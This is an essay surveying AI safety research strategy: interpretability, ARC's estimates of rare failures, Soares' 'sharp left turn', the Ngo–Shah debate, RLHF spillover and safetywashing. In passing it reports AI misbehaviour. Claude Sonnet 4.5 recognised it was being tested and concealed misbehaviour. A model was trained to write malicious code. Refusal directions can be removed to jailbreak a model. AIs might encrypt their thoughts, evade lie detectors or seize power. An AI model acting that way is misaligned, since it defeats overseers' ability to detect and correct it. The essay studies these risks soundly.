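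Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most advanced models. They have not been able to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They explained only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose those three because they looked simple.

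They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, using small components called bridges that convert activations between the two. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and carried the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. This worked less well on a second task. They suggest training a bridged sparse model for just one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. That would be much closer to what the team's colleague wants from a lie detector than to a complete account of a model.

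*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reported that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. The models it examines include the one Gao and colleagues released.

### Scores of zero

Ambitious research also needs a way to tell whether it is getting anywhere. Gao proposes two kinds of measure:

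- **Feature quality:** researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, predict its activations from the explanation alone, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. If the explanation is right, the model performs as well as before.
- **Circuit faithfulness:** in causal scrubbing, researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs that should make no difference if their explanation is correct. Again, performance should not drop.

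Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures of this kind that Gao and others can think of. Gao sees this as room for progress, and points out that AI capabilities have advanced quickly even though nobody can define AGI precisely.

However, if every method fails a test, researchers can't use it to tell whether a new method is closer to passing than the old one. They fall back on weaker tests, such as mean ablation, where they can show improvement. Gao recognises that researchers have little reason to adopt a stricter test on which their results will look no better than earlier ones, and he wants the field to value rigour more. Researchers spent years lowering the reconstruction error of SAEs, which suggests that the habit of favouring measures that show improvement is hard to break.

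### Can anyone understand a whole model?

One commenter on Gao's post asks what full understanding would mean. If one person must be able to answer any question about a model, she has to hold all its detail in her head, and AI systems absorb much of the world's detail. Giving her plenty of time for each question doesn't help, because to be certain of an answer she must rule out that some structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires knowing everything.

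A supporter could settle for answers that fall short of proof but are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but now thinks phenomena like the backup heads and negative heads in GPT-2 small make it hard in practice. The commenter also wonders why this weaker goal would still count as ambitious rather than pragmatic.

The two aims still lead to different decisions when a deeper explanation brings no gain on a proxy task. Google DeepMind's approach is to stop or change direction, whereas someone with Gao's aim continues as long as the explanation is becoming more faithful. The commenter wants most of these ambitious projects to continue anyway, partly because many of them seem more likely to apply to very different AI systems, but mainly objects to pursuing a goal for its great value when it is probably impossible to reach.

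Another commenter argues that even at their best, partial methods are less useful than full understanding, because many of them find a signal and then optimise against it. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that a lie detector flags least, it may get the most honest version or the one whose lies the detector misses. Training directly against the detector would cause this problem faster. With a deeper understanding, developers could find and correct the cause of the problem. The commenter thinks deeper understanding may also be harder for a model to evade. Someone else adds that in the worst case an AI might encrypt its thoughts, which would leave partial methods with nothing to detect.

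A higher ceiling is worth little if nobody reaches it in time. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda says that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, because competition will push companies to deploy human-level AI before researchers can understand it reliably. The commenter who argued for the higher ceiling thinks researchers could still plausibly succeed in time if they have more than a few years and AI systems can do much of the work. *Returning to ARC* is less confident about such help, because AI systems may speed up many things but still do superficial conceptual research. They might therefore not rescue ambitious projects that people have not already made systematic. If so, researchers should do the conceptual work now.

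### An assistant that understands the model

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers behind the 2022 circuit, finds pragmatic work too inattentive to how networks combine simple parts, and ambitious work indirect and perhaps impossible. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* he proposes to train AI assistants to do the understanding:

1. Choose a task that an assistant can do well only if it has learned something important about another model's internal structure, such as predicting what will happen when someone disables certain neurons.
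2. Train the assistant on a very large number of examples.
3. Design it so that people can get at what it has learned.

His example is the Predictive Concept Decoder, which answers questions about a model's behaviour from its activations. An encoder compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers using only this list, so a person can read what each answer was based on. Researchers train the system first on activations and outputs from web text, and then on users' questions.

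This avoids the objection that no human can hold all the detail, since the assistant holds it. It also gives researchers a score that improves with more data and computation. But they then have a second network that nobody understands, and its score might hardly depend on the cases that matter most. If a model deceives people once in a million answers, ignoring deception lowers the assistant's score by almost nothing. Steinhardt would let the assistant make claims that people can check, but this helps only with behaviour they think to check.

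### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, is particularly interested in rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, a developer who tests 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. ARC wants to calculate the probability of such a failure from the model's weights, without first having to observe one.

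ARC calls such a calculation a mechanistic estimate and treats it as a definition of explanation, because someone who can explain why a network performs well should be able to deduce how well it performs. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny networks for testing this idea, each with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights). ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

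| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? | Accuracy of a version built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No | 99% |

For the smallest network, each pair of numbers is a point on a plane. The network divides the plane in two, and the boundary should follow the diagonal where the numbers are equal. ARC calculated from the weights that the boundary is slightly off the diagonal, and that the region between them covers about one part in 2π × 2¹¹, or roughly 13,000, of the plane. That matches the network's measured error rate. Estimating this rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of trials.

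ARC judges such explanations in two ways. The first compares the estimate's error with random sampling's error for the same amount of computation. The second, surprise accounting, is a harder standard that adds up, in bits, the coincidences an explanation leaves unexplained. For the smallest network, ARC had to check the signs and sizes of the weights (14 bits), make four further comparisons (4 bits), and confirm two near-equalities (22 bits). The total, 40 bits, is plausibly no more than the information training had to put into the network, so ARC considers the explanation complete.

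ARC worked out what five of the 16 neurons do in the 432-parameter model. They keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest apart from one particular number. Most of the other neurons have many more connections, and ARC still can't deduce the model's 95.3% accuracy as efficiently as sampling can measure it, so it has made this a public challenge. Since language models have billions of parameters and can easily do the same task, ARC thinks the field has put too much effort into partially understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones.

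In May 2026, the ARC paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* reported a mechanistic method that beats sampling on a much larger class of networks. The method starts from the known distribution of inputs and works out the average, spread and finer statistics of the activations layer by layer. But these networks have random weights, as networks do before training, and whatever makes a model dangerous would be in the structure that training adds.

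ARC's plan for that part is much less developed. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which a researcher there speaks only for himself, says developers would watch training, record each structure as it forms, use the records to improve the estimate, and then train the model until its estimated chance of catastrophe is acceptably small. They would have to watch from the beginning because most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a finished program so thoroughly that no feasible inspection reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. The researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

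ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not interpretability, because no person has to understand the result. ARC shares Gao's hope for a method that works on any network, and it sets a standard of success that nobody can meet by reading the evidence generously.

### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do not attempt a complete account. They published evidence in July 2026 that one small part of a model's activity has a general role in its reasoning. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model says now or later:

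*J* = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

The researchers average over many positions in 1,000 texts to separate what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its role in one sentence. Multiplying a layer's activations by *J* and applying the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of words. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

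With these representations suppressed, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. The lens also helped with audits, showing "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. In some tests it showed "fake" and "fictional". Removing those representations could bring out misbehaviour that the model had otherwise concealed, much as in the steering experiments on the same model.

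The result that best supports Gao is a new training method that few people would have tried without an insight into the model's structure. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with words it might say, training it to say different things when interrupted should also change how it thinks when it isn't interrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, and mostly reverted when they removed the new concepts from its activations.

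The lens reveals only part of what happens inside a model. It can't read roughly the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or part of a word). Anthropic says that the representations it finds are not involved in most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts. An auditor therefore can't rule out a problem just because the lens shows nothing suspicious.

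### If the main goal fails

The 2022 circuit never became a full account of GPT-2 small, but researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because answers are easy to score, sentences are easy to vary, and there is a published circuit to compare with. The task has become less suitable for testing automated researchers, because an agent that appears to discover the circuit may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit as a published result and wrongly credits it to Anthropic.

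Other byproducts have little to do with safety. The circuit includes induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, discovering these heads led to better designs for another kind of language model.

Even if weight-sparse models never scale, Gao and colleagues will have produced models with known circuits, on which others can test their own methods, as the work on individual weights has begun to do. Steinhardt's assistants would probably become outdated sooner, because each one learns about a particular model. But his procedure could be repeated on the next model, and the tasks he is assembling to evaluate such assistants should be useful to people with quite different methods.

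ARC's work is the least certain to leave something useful behind if it falls short. A way to estimate rare failures would be valuable even if it worked for only some networks, but estimates for random networks may interest few people besides theorists if nobody learns to make them for trained networks. The Jacobian lens already has the clearest uses. Neuronpedia offers the lens's readings for open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one of these models.

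A researcher who wants a complete account of a language model could therefore improve her odds by starting with a much smaller network. If she solved ARC's 432-parameter network, she would know she had succeeded, and others could try her method on the next one. Her colleagues would disagree about what was missing from a mostly complete account of a large language model.

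## The objection that incremental results miss the central difficulty

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that a good lie detector, or a complete account of a small network, brings anyone much closer to controlling a very capable AI. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he argued that most of the research plans he discussed fail to address the same problem.

### Abilities that outgrow good behaviour

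Soares expects that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to work far outside the situations it was trained in, while whatever made it behave well will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He argues that the world corrects false beliefs and bad plans everywhere. An AI that misjudges how much weight a bridge can bear finds out when the bridge falls. Nothing similar corrects an AI whose goals are slightly wrong, because it can pursue a wrong goal just as competently as a right one. His main example is again human evolution, which produced minds able to reach the Moon but not minds that care about spreading their genes as such.

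If Soares is right, developers will test all their safeguards before this change but depend on them afterwards. Ten safeguards might all pass their tests and then fail together, and an eleventh of the same kind wouldn't help. Soares would welcome even a small result that helped good behaviour survive the change, since his complaint about partial results isn't their size. He also says that solving this problem would not be enough by itself and that other problems deserve work too.

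The prediction is disputed. Abilities might spread gradually, and developers would then see safeguards fail in minor ways first and could repair them. Soares wrote much of the post as conversations with imagined versions of other researchers, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of their plans.

### Two plans under the objection

One of the plans is ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In ARC's standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and people watch through a camera. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the AI may know the diamond is gone while the people see nothing wrong. ARC wants to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions truthfully using what the model knows. Soares objected that the reporter was likely to stop working just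 when the AI's abilities began to reach far beyond its training.

A defender of ARC's approach replied that Soares's objection amounted to saying that ARC might not solve ELK, because a real solution would also have to keep up with knowledge that a model acquires by means other than gradient descent. The defender found Soares's argument too vague to be helpful, but accepted that Soares could reasonably think the same of ARC's hopes.

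This is a good defence of ELK as a goal, since a reporter that kept up with everything the model knew would deal with much of Soares's problem. But it doesn't defend a partial version such as the five-person team's lie detector, which would read what today's models represent. Nobody has given a reason to expect that detector to keep up with a model that learns in new ways.

Soares also discusses Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability could help. One is that researchers may be able to predict what future systems will do if they understand how networks work and how this changes with size. Another is auditing for deception. Nanda thought researchers might manage this by examining random parts of a model, without a full audit, and he offered this approach for the case where interpretability turns out to be harder than he hopes.

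By Soares's reasoning, both could fail at the sharp left turn. Regularities found in today's models might not hold for a system that learns differently, and a clean audit beforehand would be little evidence about the system afterwards. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay on Nanda's list, quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger on why such an audit might find nothing. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model might still seize power when the chance came.

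The essay's main criticism, however, is that other methods would do better at almost everything on the list. Nanda's example of prediction was the discovery that models can suddenly gain an ability during training. According to the essay, people could see this from ordinary measurements, such as whether the model could copy a random series of words, and interpretability only linked the change to induction heads. The essay asks whether interpretability has ever revealed a phenomenon before people observed it. It has in at least one small case, when Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict the error with long nested lists.

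The essay also objects to pursuing many aims with one method, and recommends working on each aim directly. This objection is a more serious problem for reusable tools than anything in Soares's post. A tool with 20 uses is worth little if a specialised method beats it at every one, which is roughly what happened to SAEs on known concepts. But someone has to build those 20 methods, and they can't build one for a use that hasn't been thought of yet.

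The alternatives the essay recommends are also partial. They include attacking models to find their weaknesses, checking whether their answers are consistent, and watching for the preconditions of deception, such as long-term goals. Soares could raise the same objection to most of them.

Nanda has since lowered his aims. In its 2025 post, his team at Google DeepMind asks whether it is just giving up and answers "Maybe?", but it thinks it can help AGI go well without complete reverse engineering.

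The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob gives a more general reply. After someone spent several weeks looking for safety plans that covered the whole problem and found none that were clear, or even very plausible, Vaintrob strongly disagreed with looking for such plans at all. He argued that people still have very little idea what AGI will be like, what kinds of misalignment it will have or where the hard parts of checking it will be. If so, neither Soares nor the supporters of current plans can be confident about whether those plans miss the hard parts, which is a reason to spread the work across several ideas of what the hard part is.

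### Ngo's complaint and his corrections

In December 2025, Richard Ngo made a related complaint in the comments on Google DeepMind's post. He said that large parts of the field weren't even trying to do something that could solve misalignment. His examples included some evaluations of AI models, forecasts, frightening demonstrations, safety cases and SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety. "Everyone sure seems to have given up," he wrote. He thought some older researchers had given up too, but that they at least remembered what it would mean to make fundamental progress in understanding intelligence.

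Ngo corrected several parts of this after others objected:

- He had written that almost the entire field was chasing the goal of writing a persuasive memo to politicians, and changed this to most of the field.
- He added that pragmatic interpretability was significantly more principled than his other examples, and that most of his comment wasn't about it.
- He withdrew the word "marginalist", which he had used for all the work he was criticising, because it ran two complaints together.

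He then distinguished three kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Aim | Examples in the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Political | To influence politicians or company leaders, without trying to make models more aligned | Frightening demonstrations, safety cases |
| Engineering-type | To make models more aligned by whatever works | Monitoring a model's written reasoning |
| Science-type | To understand something fundamental about intelligence, so that people know in advance whether a method will work | Ambitious interpretability |

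Ngo wants more science-type work. He thinks pragmatic interpretability is officially engineering but could become mostly political. For example, a method that stops models from behaving differently during tests could help developers correct them, or it could mainly supply evidence to persuade people. The steering vectors from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit could serve either purpose, so it is hard to classify a reusable output as engineering or politics before someone uses it.

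Daniel Kokotajlo was surprised to find his scenarios of AI development on Ngo's list. He said he was making forecasts, which can't be marginal or ambitious, and plans that tried to solve nearly all the problems at once. Ngo regretted the word but still held that politically ambitious work has to involve changing the political system itself, not just getting the system to do something.

His final position is milder than his first comment suggests. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 50% and doesn't believe that everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence from first principles. He claims that researchers' contributions can be robustly positive only if they are attempting something principled. He thinks agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability are almost the only parts of AI safety that meet this standard. He can't tell whether training on human feedback, evaluations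 and nearly all governance work help, harm or make no difference. Engineering-type work might still reduce the risk, but that would take luck, which he would rather not rely on.

### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah answered that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from the kind of work Ngo had called marginalist. Anyone who thinks such work could succeed should therefore generally prefer it. He gave several examples:

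- monitoring a model's written reasoning;
- AI control, which means getting useful work safely from a model even if it is trying to misbehave;
- amplified oversight, in which AI helps people supervise AI;
- interpretability for reasoning models.

Shah thinks any of these could determine whether a catastrophe happens, though perhaps nobody could know this beforehand. He also pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what most people, including academics, call science.

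Shah's claim about progress is true of most technology, but engineers usually get to see their failures and try again. Soares fears that developers of very capable AI won't. Past progress is therefore a good guide to work on today's models, but to work on later ones only if their failures resemble those people have already seen.

Ngo and Shah also disagree about what makes people pessimistic. Shah assumed that Ngo thought catastrophe was likely, because people who dismiss engineering-type work usually do. Shah argued that if humanity is in the middle of a logistic success curve, many things should help. Someone could reject this conclusion by believing that people can't tell which changes are improvements, or that the chance of success is very low today but there is plenty of time for the necessary science, but Shah called such views exotic. Ngo thinks many people expect catastrophe partly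 because they already doubt that engineering-type work reliably helps.

Ngo suspected that he and Shah agreed about individual techniques, since neither expects any single one to make reliable progress alone. But Ngo was more willing than Shah to say that a large group of people pursuing such techniques wouldn't reliably improve things either. Shah replied that "reliably" did not capture their disagreement, because he would give any part of the field, including the scientific part, at least a 10% chance of making things worse. But he expects the total effect to be a substantial reduction in risk.

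### Whether partial measures add up

A simple model separates the two views. Suppose there is a chance *q* of some common cause, such as a sharp left turn, that defeats every safeguard at once. Otherwise each safeguard fails independently with probability *f*. The chance that all *n* safeguards fail is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *f*ⁿ

The table uses *f* = 40%, and all the numbers are illustrative. The last column shows the effect of research that makes the common cause half as likely.

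| Chance of a common cause | One safeguard fails | All three fail | All ten fail | All three fail, common cause half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 16% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 70% | 53% | 50% | 30% |
| 95% | 97% | 95% | 95% | 51% |

If the common cause is unlikely, the first few safeguards remove most of the risk, and Shah is right that many things help. If it is nearly certain, even ten safeguards achieve almost nothing, as Soares argues. The middle row may be the most useful for someone who is unsure. There, two extra safeguards reduce the risk by 17 percentage points and the next seven by only 3, whereas halving the chance of the common cause reduces it by 23. In that case, a field that already has several safeguards should move people to work on the common cause, even if Shah is right about how useful the first safeguards were.

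The model leaves out how hard each kind of progress is. Halving the chance of a sharp left turn could take decades, or nobody might know how to begin, while building a third safeguard might take a year. The model also assumes that the common cause defeats either every safeguard or none, but a more capable AI might defeat the four safeguards that depend on reading its words and leave the other six working.

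The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best evidence so far of what happens when a safety method is applied to a more capable model. The tests found no misbehaviour, at least partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. This failure fits Soares's picture on a small scale. It was easy to mistake for success because a well-aligned model would have produced the same result.

Later events fit Shah's view. People noticed the failure, and researchers partly repaired the tests with a steering vector, a method with different weaknesses. But the model often wrote that it suspected a test, an advantage that researchers might not have again. They also had few alternatives to steering. Sonnet 4.5 can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of making tests more realistic, and Google DeepMind's researchers couldn't think of any method they expected to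 work better than steering. If models learn to resist steering, the next repair may be much harder.

In an early test by Chen and colleagues on Claude Opus 4.8, a single set of training examples dealt with ten faults together. This suggests that developers can correct several known faults in one model without the corrections cancelling each other out. But Soares is worried about whether corrections last as models become more capable, and a result for one model doesn't address that.

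Researchers could study this more directly by testing an unchanged safeguard on each new generation of models. The team might run its first lie detector and two other safeguards on every later model, and record whether all three miss the same cases. If the safeguards decline slowly and at different times, people will have time to replace them. If they all fail on the same model, Soares's common cause looks more likely.

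Even a good record would prove little about the generation that matters most. Five generations without a joint failure would give a 6 in 7 chance of avoiding one in the sixth, by the formula used earlier for Wentworth's plans. Soares would call that too optimistic, because the sixth generation isn't a random draw from the same set as the first five.

### Knowing beforehand that a method works

Ngo says he once didn't care whether people would know in advance that a method works, but now does. Shah is willing to go without this knowledge. The value of knowing depends on what developers would do with the knowledge.

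Suppose a method has a 70% chance of keeping a new system safe. If competition forces the company to deploy the system anyway, finding out beforehand whether the method works leaves the chance of disaster at 30%. If the company would wait after learning that the method fails, finding out removes the whole 30%. A full solution that developers can justify in advance is therefore most valuable where they or their governments can stop deployment. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued similarly that if there is too little time for the real work, people should try to get more, and wanted more researchers to consider moving into activism and policy.

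Partial results can also help people decide to stop, because it is easier to show that a system is dangerous than to show that it is safe. A lie detector that catches half of all deceptive models can't show that the models it passes are safe. But each time it catches one and the team confirms the finding another way, the company has a reason to wait. Ngo might class this as political work, since it depends on persuading people, but it would still reduce the risk if they were persuaded in time.

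### Reusable work on fundamentals

The objection targets incremental work, but much of the reusable work in agent foundations isn't incremental. Soares himself defended deconfusion as a way to help developers whose designs nobody could predict. A theorem about which goals survive when a system learns to think in new ways would be highly reusable and would also address the problem he considers central. Ngo's two exceptions, agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability, have produced many of the field's reusable concepts and tools.

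Work on fundamentals can still miss the central difficulty. Logical induction, for instance, doesn't establish whether an AI's goals will survive an increase in its abilities. Someone might eventually use it to answer that question, but that possibility gives it only incidental utility. To answer Soares's objection, the mathematician in the team of five has to explain how her work bears on the reason safeguards might fail together.

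She may not be able to test that explanation soon. For such cases, one commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggested that a researcher can go without a proxy task if she can explain why her goal makes one hard to find and why she expects further work to be worthwhile anyway. Someone replied that this was reasonable but a high bar. This standard would allow some of the science that Ngo wants, without accepting curiosity as a sufficient reason for every project.

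The team's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks a common cause is and what others are already doing about it. If joint failure seems unlikely, the team should build the lie detector, preferably one that fails in different cases from existing monitors. If joint failure seems likely and the team expects developers to have time to wait, betting on a full solution becomes much more attractive. The examples of known deception would be useful in both cases if the team collected them from several generations of models, because researchers could then see which methods stop working as models improve.

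## When reusable safety results are put to harmful use

Capability spillover happens when people use a safety result to make AI systems more powerful or to deploy them sooner. A reusable result works outside the project that produced it, usually on several kinds of model, and product developers want the same from any tool. For example, a method that gets a model to do what people ask is useful both to a researcher who wants the model to be honest and to a company that wants to sell it.

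Some harmful uses of safety results have little to do with capabilities. Automated researchers protected models against jailbreaks by editing the direction that controls refusals, but Google DeepMind's researchers showed that anyone with a model's weights can jailbreak it by removing that direction.

### A popular tool with a negative total

The value model can count harm separately if each scenario gets a second term:

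*V* = sum over all scenarios of *p* × (*u* × *v* − *h* × *d*)

Here *h* is the chance that people put the output to harmful use, and *d* is the damage if they do, in the same units as *v*. The table compares the lie detector with a training method that nearly every company adopts. The numbers are illustrative and the same in all four scenarios, with *v* = 2 and *d* = 2.5.

| Output | *u* | *h* | Benefit | Harm | Total |
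|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | 50% | 10% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Popular training method | 90% | 90% | 1.8 | 2.25 | −0.45 |

The training method does almost twice as much good as the detector, but its total is negative. A total is positive only if *u*/*h* is greater than *d*/*v*, which is 1.25 here. For the training method *u*/*h* is 1, so if both kinds of use grow in proportion, the loss grows too.

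### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main real case. It works in three steps:

1. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one.
2. Researchers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), so scores of 2 and 1 mean a 73% chance.
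3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

People judge only a sample of answers, and a reward model trained on those judgments can then score as many others as needed. The procedure works for any quality that people can recognise when they compare two answers, whether or not it relates to safety.

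Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. His *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) explains that in the simplest plausible plans for alignment, people judge a model's actions and train it to act in ways they judge good. He expected basic versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and because a model might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted to work on remedies, but before 2017 most machine learning researchers thought training on human judgements was too expensive, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. He developed RLHF partly to change their minds.

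Several more elaborate plans need the same ingredients as RLHF, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In Wentworth's terms, RLHF dealt with a robust bottleneck, and companies that wanted to sell chatbots turned out to have the same one.

RLHF moved into products gradually. Christiano and his colleagues published their first results in 2017, and a larger team led by Geoffrey Irving finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members began to apply it to products, and this work grew into a separate team under Ryan Lowe. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained partly with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had about 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

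### Days or weeks

In January 2023 Christiano still thought the early work had been valuable. Researchers could now build a basic solution and study how it failed, where before they could only argue about failures that nobody had seen. He answered four charges against it:

- **It sped up AI.** He thought that training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would increasingly have developed RLHF for themselves. Holding it back would also have led people to underestimate AI systems, and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed.
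- **It hides problems.** A model can learn to do things that look fine but aren't. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models that mislead their judges.
- **It is less safe than the alternatives.** These include training a model to imitate people, and giving a model that only predicts text a context in which useful text should follow. Christiano thought the charge was probably false for equally useful models, but he was uncertain and suspected that the differences were small.
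- **The whole approach is impractical.** He accepted that this would be a powerful objection if it were true, because most of the benefits would then not be real. But he thought the arguments for it were weak for systems only modestly more capable than people.

In a footnote that he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. That might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

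Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, thought the effect was much larger. He argued in the comments that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that RLHF accounted for most of its success. Christiano thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was easy to use, that OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to the public, and that people hadn't noticed how good language models already were.

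The two then came closer in the longer discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was happy to accept that. He estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the $10 billion would do perhaps three to five times as much to speed up AI as other AI investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

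There is little evidence on how much of this was due to RLHF. OpenAI trained one model, text-davinci-002, on answers that people had rated highly, and its successor with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference, though the two models may also have differed in other ways. A critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed too badly behaved to sell, but the claim that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF was an outsider's guess.

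Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that people have to weigh any harm against the benefits. If companies would have built the popular training method in the table themselves after a quarter of the period in which it matters, the researchers who released it early caused only a quarter of the harm, or 0.56. If safety researchers could never have used the companies' private versions, the whole benefit of 1.8 still counts and the total is about 1.2. If they could have used them just as well, the benefit also shrinks to a quarter and the total is −0.1. "Others would have done it" is therefore a good defence only when it reduces the harm more than the benefit.

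In another comment, Christiano writes that the most compelling argument against his impact is that most follow-up work to RLHF didn't work very well with GPT-3. If researchers had to wait for better models before they could test the remedies, they gained less from having RLHF early. The benefit outweighs the loss of a few weeks if those remedies eventually work on very capable systems, but otherwise the time is simply lost.

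### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

MIRI tried to prevent spillover by keeping its results private. Under the policy Soares explained in 2018, most new results stayed inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

He compared what deconfusion might produce to interval arithmetic and to probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that users know how large the rounding errors can be. It doesn't speed anything up, and if MIRI's insights were like this, MIRI should share them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI couldn't tell which its own insights would resemble, and thought it could take years to find out.

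Soares also thought that secrecy helped people think. Some MIRI researchers noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences for capabilities they hadn't yet worked out. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where everyone knew that nothing would get out. Soares expected MIRI to make faster progress if it didn't stop to explain results that outsiders couldn't use yet.

He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback and raise money. The later it released a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they would be to waste effort rediscovering it.

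The research programme that MIRI began in 2017 largely failed, and outsiders could reuse little of it because MIRI had kept the details private. By contrast, researchers at Google could take up reflective oracles ten years later because MIRI had published them. Outsiders can't tell whether secrecy prevented any harm. Soares thought spillover mattered less if deep learning was already close to AGI, because new concepts would then have little time to influence how people built it.

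### Safety scores that rise with ability

Spillover can also go unnoticed if people count a gain in ability as a gain in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how easily this can happen:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as maths and common sense, and put the tests on a common scale.
2. They calculated the weighted sum of these scores on which the models differed most. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation.
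3. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation.

If there are *n* models and no ties, this correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

For example, if the five most capable models, in order, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth for safety, the squared differences between the two rankings add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%.

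Two common measures of alignment correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous models. For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. The results were almost the same when Ren and colleagues replaced the capability score with the amount of computation used in training. A company could therefore report progress on "alignment" just by training a larger model. Both measures give higher scores to answers that people like, which is also what RLHF usually trains for.

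If a property correlates highly with capability, it will probably improve without any safety research, though it may still be important. A low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good. Ren and colleagues found it hard to guess beforehand which benchmarks would correlate with capability, so they recommend that researchers report the correlation for each new benchmark.

Later benchmarks seem to have a different weakness. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. But *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that three benchmarks for the safety of AI agents ranked the same 18 models differently. On R-Judge, one of the three, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same ability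 ranked models consistently, but benchmarks for the same safety concept did not. This may be because many safety concepts have several parts. Even so, a company that can choose its safety benchmark may well find one that makes its model look good.

### Interpretability as part of training

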